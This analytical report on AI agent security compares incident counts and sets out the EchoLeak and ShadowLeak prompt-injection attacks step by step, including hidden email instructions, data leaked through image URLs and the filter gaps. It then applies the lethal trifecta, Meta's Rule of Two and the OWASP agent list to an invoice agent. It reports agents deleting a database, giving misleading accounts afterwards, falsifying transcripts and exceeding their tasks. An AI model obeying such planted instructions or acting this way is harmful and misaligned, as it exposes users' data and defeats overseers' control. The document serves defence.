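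### How far to trust the count

The figures in the table add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They also give the number of exposure cases as 18 in one passage and 22 in another. They first define the 188 as cases without an outside attacker, but later as cases that involved companies' production environments.

Some of their examples are doubtful. They attribute the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from an AI chatbot at Sears to a publicly accessible database, which would have exposed the records whether or not a chatbot had produced them. Another example, a trading agent that lost 62% of its money, may simply have traded badly within its instructions. They also list three separate incidents with bills of exactly $47,000, which could be a coincidence or one story that spread in several versions.

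Halamish and Tokarev also used a model to sort the records, which could have introduced errors. If the model relied on summaries like the OECD's entry on Meta, it would have had no record of the employee who acted between the agent's advice and the exposure. Manual review should catch some of these errors, but they do not say how many records they checked or how often they disagreed with the model.

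Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported publicly. The current version of Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* states that its sources skew towards incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported". Companies rarely disclose brief internal exposures, and Meta's became public because The Information had seen internal documents. The true share of incidents that involve access to data is therefore probably higher than a tenth.

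Claw Times reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, a security company. In it, 65% of organisations said they had experienced a security incident caused by AI agents in the previous year, and 61% listed data exposure among the consequences. Respondents may have counted minor events, and Token Security has products to sell. But a company can admit to an exposure in a survey without telling the public, which could explain much of the gap between these figures and the number of publicly known incidents.

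Counts of deletions also vary. Adversa AI, another security vendor, found nine publicly documented cases in fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. Cyera found 65 cases of deletion over a longer period, but its collection includes complaints that individual users posted on GitHub, which could account for much of the difference.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. This is plausible, but to tell whether each agent became more dangerous, they would need to know how many agents were in use and how much more willing people had become to report accidents.

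Cyera's commercial interest is clearest in its recommendations. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) introduces a Cyera series that promotes its product Agent Guardian. It argues that a company can't fully control an agent's tools, identity or reading of its instructions, but can control which data the agent reaches. This argument suits Cyera's data security business, but is in tension with its earlier advice. The first recommendation in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is to require approval before irreversible actions such as deletion. That is a control on tools, and it would have protected Lemkin's database.

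The second recommendation is to give an agent no more authority than the person it represents. This is sound advice, and it would have kept the invoice agent out of payroll if the person it worked for had no right to see salaries. It would not have saved Lemkin's records, because he was entitled to delete them, or prevented the agent's post at Meta, assuming the engineer was free to answer a colleague's question.

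## EchoLeak: an outsider's text turns an assistant against its user

The accidents at Meta, Replit and PocketOS happened without an attacker. In a hijack, an outsider steers the agent. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could have obtained confidential company data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it.

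### How an unopened email could leak company data

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files the employee is allowed to see. It gives the model whatever looks relevant, and the model writes an answer from it. The search includes emails from outside the company, so a stranger's text can reach the model. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes what that text could do.

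The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. The email could sit in the inbox until the employee asked about something related, and Copilot would then retrieve it along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot would pick out sensitive details from those documents and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software requested the image to display it, the request would send the details to the attacker, and the employee would see at most a broken image.

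Microsoft had three defences against such an attack, and each had a gap. One filter checked for injected instructions but missed them because the email read like ordinary business correspondence. Another removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in one particular format. The software also blocked images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from outside addresses on request.

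Copilot never exceeded the employee's permissions. It was a confused deputy, using the employee's access for a sender who had none. Loading an image was enough to pass data to outsiders, though a company might reasonably have assumed that Copilot had no way of doing this because it couldn't send emails by itself.

### How serious it was, and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard severity scale. NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both rated the attack as easy, with no account or user action required, and the loss of confidentiality as high, according to the record in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws. The record also shows that Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects beyond Copilot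 and a small risk of altered data. Microsoft's assessment seems better, since the data at risk came from mail and files outside the assistant.

Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and some links from outside content, and reportedly gave customers ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

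No victim has come to light. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Three days after the disclosure, the US cyber security agency CISA recorded exploitation of the flaw as "none". Probably nobody was harmed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the public has to rely mostly on Microsoft. Microsoft ran the servers, so it was better placed than anyone to check, and customers would have struggled to notice a leak that looked like a broken image. The flaw also stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it.

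Between April 2023 and February 2025, researchers showed that 14 other products were open to attacks similar to EchoLeak, according to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate how new EchoLeak was when they call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a live AI product. Aim Security claims only that it was the first such flaw to need no click.

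Researchers later demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from the AI provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing.

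### Why filters keep missing attacks

Microsoft could close the gaps that EchoLeak used, but the model would still receive instructions and documents as one run of text, which is the weakness David C described. The sentence "please confirm the amount" could be an instruction from the finance department to the invoice agent or a line in a supplier's letter meant for a human, and its wording doesn't prove which.

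Reddy and Gujral recommend that developers put labels around outside text and instruct the model to treat everything inside them only as information. This helps, but the labels are part of the same input as the outside text, and the model follows them only because training has made that likely.

A separate filter has much the same problem, because it also relies on the text's wording, which an attacker can vary endlessly. Willison is suspicious of vendors who advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". That rate would be useful against random faults, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until the filter misses it.

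*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper whose 14 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested this on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). For most of the defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. The researchers' attacks, which adapted over many attempts, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Human attackers defeated all 12 in a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises the results.

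A fraudster who emails invoices to a company gets less feedback than these attackers did, so the results overstate the danger from a single message. But the results do show that a defence's score against a fixed list of old attacks is a poor measure of its security.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

An attacker's chance of hijacking a model depends heavily on the number of attempts, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reports. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model's task also mattered, since none of the 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards.

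The security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 100 attempts about 99%. The measured 63% is far lower, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. An attacker gains less from repeated attempts in the hard situations, but can look for an easy one.

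Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

Opus 5 did worse in two other tests. In November 2026 the security vendor PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time with five attempts.

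The other result concerns auto mode, which checks each action Claude Code takes. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 runs succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for auto mode, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

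| Test of Opus 5 | Size or attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 5 attempts | 10.0% |
| Rehberger's targeted attack, auto mode on | A small sample | Roughly 60–80% |

Rehberger arranged for a sensible way of carrying out an ordinary request to end with the agent running his code. Although this was a hijack, he never instructed the model to do anything harmful, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would have found nothing. One researcher's success with one attack is weak evidence of the average risk, but it does show the limits of the 0.00% figure, which covered only the 72 scenarios the firm had thought to try.

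PromptArmor's figures are more useful for comparing models, because it gave all 22 the same test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the most resistant, at 2.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 10.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 was the least resistant, at 91.4%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and chose attacks that work on leading models, so its absolute rates are probably higher than an ordinary company would see.

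The choice of model matters, but a newer one isn't always safer. GPT-6 Astra was far more resistant than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 33.3%. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with freely available weights, fell for half the attacks, compared with 31.4% for the earlier Kimi K3. Companies that run their own models to keep data in-house may therefore face a greater risk of hijacking.

A low failure rate can also hide weakness to the attacks that matter most for agents. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through the chat, but more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A hijacker can normally use only the second route, because the user controls the chat.

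Even 2% is hard for a company to dismiss. A fraudster who sent an invoice with that chance of success to 1,000 companies with similar agents could expect to hijack about 20 agents at almost no cost. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Companies therefore also need to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an outsider could use an agent to steal data. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, reads untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written) and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

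Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, classed the Copilot flaw as a case of the trifecta. Copilot could read the employee's files, strangers could send it text by email, and its answers could load images from the internet. The third condition is very easy to meet, because an agent can pass data to an outsider by loading an image, requesting a web page or showing a link for its user to click.

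When researchers report such a flaw, vendors usually fix it by blocking the route by which data leaves. Willison points out that this does not protect people who assemble their own agents from separate tools. Tools for reading mail, searching company files and browsing the web may each be safe alone, but an agent with all three is not.

The invoice agent fails this test because it reads whatever suppliers send, queries the company's private databases and writes back to suppliers. Least privilege requires removing payroll access from its token, but the agent would still fail because the payments ledger is private too. A hijacker could no longer learn salaries but could still find out what the company pays a competing supplier.

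### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It applies to a session, meaning one continuous run in which the model keeps the same text in its input. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
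- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A human, or some other reliable check, has to approve what it does.

The main difference between Meta's rule and the trifecta is that Meta's rule also covers changes an agent makes. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent update supplier records but blocks it from sending anything out. The agent passes Willison's test, because no data can leave. But a hidden instruction in an invoice could make it replace a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, and the next payment would go to the fraudster. Under Meta's rule, the agent would need approval for that change.

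Willison welcomed the rule for covering this kind of harm, but later updated his post *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it reads untrusted text and can change things but has no access to private data. Such an agent can still do damage. For example, an invoice agent with no database access could send every supplier a fraudster's message from the company's real address.

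### What each rule costs the invoice agent

Both rules give the company a choice of what to remove, and the options differ greatly in how much of the agent's usefulness survives.

| What the company removes | How the agent then works | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads invoices only from senders the company trusts | Staff must process invoices from everyone else |
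| Private data | It reads invoices and writes to suppliers, but cannot query any database | It can't match invoices to payments, which was its whole job |
| Sending and changing | It matches invoices and drafts letters, and a clerk sends them | A clerk must check every letter |

A company that gets most of its invoices from regular suppliers could restrict the agent to those senders, but a fraudster who takes over a supplier's mailbox can send a hidden instruction from a familiar address. The agent would still have the access and the means to act on it.

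Having a clerk approve the letters is the best of the three options for this agent. If the agent writes 40 letters a week and each takes two minutes to check, the clerk spends 80 minutes a week checking them and the company keeps the automatic matching. The clerk needs to see everything that would leave the company, including the addresses behind any links or images, because EchoLeak hid its data in such an address. Plain-text letters would be easier to check. The agent must also have no other way to send data out of the company, such as a web browser.

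Meta warns that a user may approve requests blindly. After several hundred harmless letters, a clerk probably will not read the next one closely. The approval step is still worth having, but as the agent makes more requests, it becomes less reliable and takes more time.

The company could keep more of the automation by splitting the work into two sessions, following the privilege rule that David C passed on. The session that uses the ledger would receive only an invoice number and an amount. If ordinary software checks that these are a number and an amount, they can't contain a hidden instruction. A fraudster could still submit a false amount, as they could to a human clerk.

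In this version, the agent can no longer understand explanations. A supplier might write that an invoice is £140 lower because some goods arrived damaged. The agent with full access could have read the note and matched the payment, but the split version would get only an unexplained difference and pass it to a clerk. That loss matters little for a company whose suppliers mostly send standard invoices. It would matter much more for an assistant like Copilot, whose users want it to read free text from anyone and combine it with their own files.

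Neither rule does much about overreach. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so the company would still have to remove payroll access from the token.

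## The OWASP list of agent risks as a threat model

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two help a company judge whether an outsider could hijack its agent. They do not cover an agent that overreaches, an employee who misuses it or software that has been tampered with. For those, a company needs a threat model, which is a structured account of what it has to protect, who or what threatens it, how they could reach it and what would stop them. Security firms often base their threat models on the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks from December 2025.

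### Who wrote the list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, led by a nonprofit foundation, that publishes free guidance on software security. Companies commonly use OWASP's Top 10 lists as a baseline, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Before its list of agent risks, OWASP published one in 2023 for applications built on language models.

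More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agent list over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). A review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations then examined it. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, describes the aim as combining real incidents with expert views.

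Many of those experts work for companies that sell security products. Keren Katz, who helped lead the project, works at the security firm Tenable, and one of the endorsements OWASP published with the list also recommends the endorser's own product. The public bodies on the review board provide some protection against bias, but vendors had a commercial reason to want a long list of dangers.

Nobody knows how often each risk leads to harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. They warn that such a collection reflects what people disclosed and can't show how often deployed agents fail. Their employer sells agent security products, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

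### Ten risks, by where trouble enters

OWASP gives each risk a code from ASI01 to ASI10, after its Agentic Security Initiative.

| Where trouble enters | OWASP category | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | A hidden line in an invoice changes what the agent is trying to do |
| Tools | Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The agent uses its permitted email tool to send private documents to a stranger |
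| Tools | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent runs a script that came with a supplier's attachment |
| Identity | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The token copied from a senior accountant opens payroll |
| Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | A tampered program for reading PDF files copies every invoice to an attacker |
| Memory | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | A false note about a supplier's bank affects every later match |
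| Other agents | Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) | A forged message tells the company's payment agent that an invoice has been matched |
| Other agents | Cascading failures (ASI08) | The invoice agent makes a wrong match, and the payment agent pays it |
| People | Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | A clerk approves a fraudulent payment because the agent called it verified |
| The agent's own behaviour | Rogue agents (ASI10) | The agent acts outside its job and keeps doing so |

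Some of the listed risks have already occurred on a large scale. In March 2026 an attack bot uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, to PyPI. They had nearly 47,000 downloads in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

Poisoned memory differs from a goal hijack because it lasts. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack that planted false text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. The text could still distort Gemini's answers weeks later, even if the original message had been deleted.

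The categories overlap a lot. Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP codes to the 451 records within the list's scope, and 350 needed more than one code. This is partly because an attack passes through several stages. For example, a hidden instruction hijacks the agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool to carry out the instruction, and a person trusts the result. Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten categories.

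*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) would cut the list down much further. It argues that two attacks, prompt injection through outside content and the poisoning of memory or context, cover every category that targets what is distinctive about agents. It treats the rest as older software risks or as problems outside the application. This is simpler for studying attacks, but it excludes accidents. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which did real harm.

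### Identity and privilege abuse

Sotiropoulos says this risk arises "when an agent inherits more authority than it should have". OWASP's fuller definition covers someone exploiting the trust and delegation in agents to gain access and get around controls, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by Chris Hughes, who sat on the review board.

An agent can gain excess authority when another agent delegates too much access to it, or when it keeps a credential in memory after the job that needed it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, describes a manager agent that hands its full access to a worker agent with a narrow task. In an example from Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), a customer-support agent reuses an administrator's token from earlier work and opens restricted staff records.

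The confused deputy problem can also arise between two agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, a programming assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker then sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it.

PointGuard AI traces the problem to identity systems designed for people. An agent without its own identity acts under somebody else's, so the log attributes its actions to that person, and nobody can give the agent narrower rights than that person has. The invoice agent has its own account, so the payroll log attributes its actions correctly, but the administrator gave the account a senior accountant's permissions.

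OWASP recommends permissions that cover one task and expire, separate identities for separate agents, and authorisation for each action. An expiring token would help if a thief copied it, but it would not stop the invoice agent from reading payroll while the token was still valid. Authorisation for each action could stop the agent if the software making the decision had a rule against payroll queries.

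The payroll search may not belong in this category. OWASP defines tool misuse as an agent using a legitimate tool unsafely while "within its authorized privileges". The invoice agent's token allowed the search but the company didn't intend it, so the classification depends on which of these "authorized" refers to. The law on unauthorised access has the same ambiguity. A company should probably file the case under identity, because narrowing the token works whatever the agent does. Treating it as tool misuse could lead the company to rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the token unchanged.

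### Rogue agents

OWASP defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically". Read literally, this would exclude an invoice agent that accessed payroll records while looking for £2,140. But Sotiropoulos also includes agents that have become misaligned, and Microsoft includes agents that drift. Kumar and colleagues go further and include a form of misuse, in which an adversary operates the agent.

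The category covers what an agent does after it starts to go wrong, whatever the cause. Snyk illustrates this with a fictional agent called Indexer, which catalogues documents for a company's internal search. Indexer reads a planted memo suggesting that rarely opened documents matter less. It applies this idea to every document it handles afterwards, so security warnings, which few people open, drop out of the search results. Indexer uses only the access it has, so checking each action separately reveals nothing wrong.

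Snyk compares this to an accident at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. After a faulty software update, old code began placing unintended but technically valid trades, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that this kind of failure predates language models.

Snyk proposes catching such drift with a manifest, a machine-readable statement of the inputs, tools and outputs an agent should use. Software around the agent would block anything else, even where the agent's token allowed it. A manifest for the invoice agent would rule out payroll, though removing payroll access from the token is simpler. Manifests would be more useful for an agent that needs sensitive access for some tasks but not others. Snyk acknowledges that stating an agent's intended behaviour this way is an emerging practice.

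In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Jha and colleagues (2026) list no controls for rogue agents because they think the risk requires an agent to operate undetected across an environment, which a coding agent on one system does not do. Yet Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose Replit's coding agent as their example of the category. Experts can read the definition so differently that it is a poor basis for deciding what to defend against.

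### A threat model for the invoice agent

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) advises companies to use the list for threat modelling before they deploy any agent. The ten risks are the same for every company, so each one has to start by identifying what it could lose.

The most valuable assets the invoice agent can reach are the payroll records and the suppliers' bank details. A leak of salaries would hurt staff, and a false bank detail would send money to a thief. The payments ledger is less sensitive, though competing suppliers would like to see it. The company's email address is also an asset because suppliers trust messages sent from it. The token is another, since anyone who copied it could do whatever the agent can.

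Several people could cause harm. A fraudster can pose as a supplier or take over a real supplier's mailbox. A clerk can ask the agent for salaries, and whoever maintains one of the agent's packages can tamper with it. The administrator has already made one mistake by copying a role. The agent is also a threat actor, because it can do damage that nobody wants.

Outside text enters through the mailbox, but it can also be in the company's own databases. Supplier records often contain names, addresses and notes that suppliers typed themselves, and any of those fields could contain a hidden instruction. Other entry points are the clerk's requests, software updates and any notes the agent keeps between runs.

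A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Supplier text crosses one when it enters the model's input. The company can enforce little there, as EchoLeak showed. Most of the controls should go where the agent queries a database, where a letter leaves the company and where a match leads to a payment, because ordinary software can apply fixed rules at those points.

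| Likely path | OWASP category | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't match a payment and searches payroll | Identity and privilege abuse, or tool misuse | Remove payroll from the token |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send salaries to a fraudster | Goal hijack | Remove payroll from the token; have a clerk approve letters |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent change a supplier's bank details | Goal hijack | Let the token read supplier records but not edit them |
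| A clerk asks for colleagues' salaries | No clear category; rogue agents on the widest reading | Remove payroll from the token |
| A tampered package steals the token | Supply chain | Use fixed, checked versions; make the token expire |
| A false note leads the agent to call a fraudulent payment verified | Memory poisoning, then trust exploitation | Have the clerk check bank details at their source |
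| The agent finds a supplier's website password in an old email and logs in to look for an invoice | Rogue agents | Block other internet access; let the agent report "no match" |

How often each kind of unauthorised access could happen matters as much as how much harm it would do. Suppose the agent handles 300 invoices a week and can't match 2% of them. That gives it about 310 occasions a year to look in payroll, whereas a fraudster might try a hidden instruction once or twice. The fraudster would do more damage, because salaries that the agent reads by mistake probably stay inside the company.

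One easy change deals with both, so the company doesn't need to decide which is worse. A token that can only read the ledger and supplier records closes the first four paths and limits what a thief could do in the fifth. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) draws on OWASP and the six agencies' guidance to give similar advice, saying that an agent should count as a separate party with its own permissions and should start on low-risk work.

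OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs. This limits what the agent can decide alone, whereas least privilege limits what it can access. The company might let the agent record a match when the amounts agree exactly but require a clerk's decision whenever they differ by more than £50. A fraudster's false invoice could still get through if the amount looked right, so a human should confirm any new bank details by phoning a number already on file.

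Sotiropoulos suggests which categories deserve most attention for each kind of agent. For a single agent that a company builds itself, he picks seven, leaving out supply chain and the two that involve other agents. Leaving out supply chain looks unwise after the LiteLLM attack, because even a simple invoice agent depends on packages that strangers maintain.

### Testing the list on real incidents

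Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify EchoLeak under goal hijack and Replit's deletion under rogue agents. Both incidents came before the list and helped to shape it. The incidents of 2026 are a fairer test of the list, because OWASP wrote its categories without knowing about them.

| Incident | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Goal hijack | Well; an outsider's email redirected Copilot |
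| Replit's deleted database | Rogue agents, in OWASP's view | Poorly; tool misuse describes the deletion better |
| Meta's forum answer | Human-agent trust exploitation | Partly; an employee trusted bad advice, but nobody set out to exploit that trust |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Rogue agents, with code execution, identity abuse and cascading failures | Well, but only with several labels |
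| Claude and Gemini in real companies; the British test | Rogue agents | Partly; the label does not cover badly designed tests |
| WorkOS and the Indian organisations | None for the victims | Poorly; they were not running the agents |

OWASP's reading of the Replit case is doubtful. Its definition of tool misuse gives deleting valuable data as an example, and there is no evidence that Replit's agent was malicious or compromised. Sotiropoulos says the database was Replit's, but it was Jason Lemkin's. He includes the case partly because the agent gave misleading answers afterwards, but a false statement about a rollback is weak evidence that the agent meant to conceal anything.

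Messages between agents were central to the Hugging Face break-in, but OWASP's category for inter-agent communication fits the incident badly. The category mainly covers forged, altered or replayed messages, and OWASP recommends digital signatures and authentication. The "GO" that restarted one hesitant OpenAI agent came from a real agent on the same message board, so a signature would only have confirmed who sent it. OpenAI needed a rule that no agent could authorise another to go beyond its task, and software to enforce that rule.

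WorkOS's weaknesses were not specific to AI, so ordinary application security is more useful to it than the agent list. OWASP wrote the list for people who build or run agents, but a company that runs none can still be the victim of one.

This gap affects operators too. The laboratories' agents had little sensitive data in their sandboxes, so a threat model that covered only the laboratory's own assets might have rated the tests as low risk, yet the agents attacked outsiders. Any threat model for an agent should therefore list as assets the other people's systems it could reach, which is why the invoice agent's table includes a supplier's website. The trifecta has the same gap, since it concerns theft of data the agent can already read.

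### One label for two different faults

OWASP's rogue category covers both agents that an outsider has compromised and agents that have gone wrong on their own. The two problems require different preventive measures.

A company prevents hijacks by keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools and checking what the agent does with it. These measures would not have stopped Anthropic's research model, whose instructions came from its own testers. Permission to quit a broken task did work on that model in replays. Training and solvable tasks also matter for misaligned agents, but they would do little to stop a fraudster's invoice from hijacking an agent.

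OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security argues that safety and security teams should no longer work separately on agents that act on live data. As Help Net Security summarises the reasoning, nobody attacked Replit's agent, but an attacker could have used prompt injection to exploit the same permissions. The argument is right about limiting damage but less persuasive about prevention, because a team that has only tested its agent against planted instructions knows little about how the agent behaves when a task is impossible.

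Common tests have this weakness. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases for agents in InjecAgent involved an attacker's instruction, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about the 92 failures without an adversary. OWASP could fix much of the confusion by splitting its last category in two.

Others criticise the list for what it leaves out. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds it useful for testing but says it contains little on the stages of a system's life and is hard to turn into specific controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, though a Cisco employee sat on OWASP's review board and praised the list's rigour. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates OWASP's wider agent guidance only moderate on data leakage, on tracing agents' identities and on models' unpredictability.

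The OWASP list may also omit tampering with records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) compared known attacks on agents with three catalogues and found that none covered such tampering, although the OWASP catalogue it used was the one for language models. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. If an invoice agent can edit its own log, an investigator could be unable to tell a hijack from a mistake.

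### Attackers' techniques and the insider threat

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, created it as an extension of ATT&CK, its older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. An analyst investigating a hijacked invoice agent could use ATLAS to describe each step, from the planted instruction to the stolen data, and then compare the attack with others, which OWASP's categories are too broad to allow.

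ATLAS is much less useful when there is no attacker. Trend Micro observed in 2024 that ATLAS did not address rogue AI directly, although it included techniques such as prompt injection that can subvert an agent. MITRE keeps updating the catalogue, but an agent's overreach will always fit awkwardly in a list of attackers' techniques. Trend Micro also noted that a subverted agent can itself carry out the tactics in ATT&CK, so a victim like WorkOS could use ATT&CK to describe what an agent did on its network without knowing who sent it or why.

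The insider-threat model starts with a company's own staff, who already have valid accounts. The company therefore watches for behaviour that doesn't fit a person's job, divides sensitive duties between people and removes access quickly when something looks wrong. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls a rogue agent an "autonomous insider threat" and recommends similar measures. These measures suit the invoice agent well, because a payroll query is unusual for an account that matches invoices, and an agent that drafts a payment should not also approve it.

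*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" more narrowly, for an agent that training has left with a subtly wrong goal. It defines such an agent as one that behaves well in tests and misbehaves only in real use, so the claim that no test before release can detect it follows from the definition, not from evidence about real agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents misbehaved during tests, which gave the laboratories a chance to study them. The survey's warning matters more when a company stops monitoring an agent because it passed its tests.

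The comparison with employees has limits. A company can deter staff with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, and colleagues may notice that someone is angry or in debt, but an agent gives no such signs. A hijacked agent is also more like an employee deceived by a fraudster than a disloyal one, so searching it for bad motives would waste time. Several hundred agents could also go wrong together in one afternoon, which few insider programmes expect of employees.

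### From a list to products and a standard

Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks both use OWASP's categories to organise what they sell. Microsoft links each risk to features of Copilot Studio, its software for building agents, and Agent 365, its software for overseeing them. For rogue agents, for example, it notes that an agent in Copilot Studio cannot change its own logic unless someone publishes a new version. This restriction would stop one kind of drift, but Replit's agent was able to delete a database without changing its logic.

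Palo Alto Networks' guide covers all ten categories, giving general advice on each and then describing the relevant parts of the company's product, Prisma AIRS. The advice is useful even to a company that buys nothing. For rogue agents, it includes defining normal behaviour for each agent and being able to cut off access immediately. A buyer can learn which problems a product is meant to address from a claim that it covers all ten categories, but the claim is not evidence that the product works.

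OWASP has added to its guidance during 2026. "Excessive agency", giving a model more power or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's new list for language model applications (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*). That fits the year's incidents, many of which involved agents with more access or freedom than their work required. *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) describes a separate list for skills, the add-on instructions and code that people install to teach an agent a new task. In November OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide for people who build and defend agents.

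The most practical addition is the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) announced as part of its project on 2 September. Agent platforms differ in whether and how they let outside software inspect an agent's actions. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines common points at which a platform pauses and applies a company's rules to decide what happens next. A company could write one rule that blocks the invoice agent from payroll and keep using that rule after moving to another platform.

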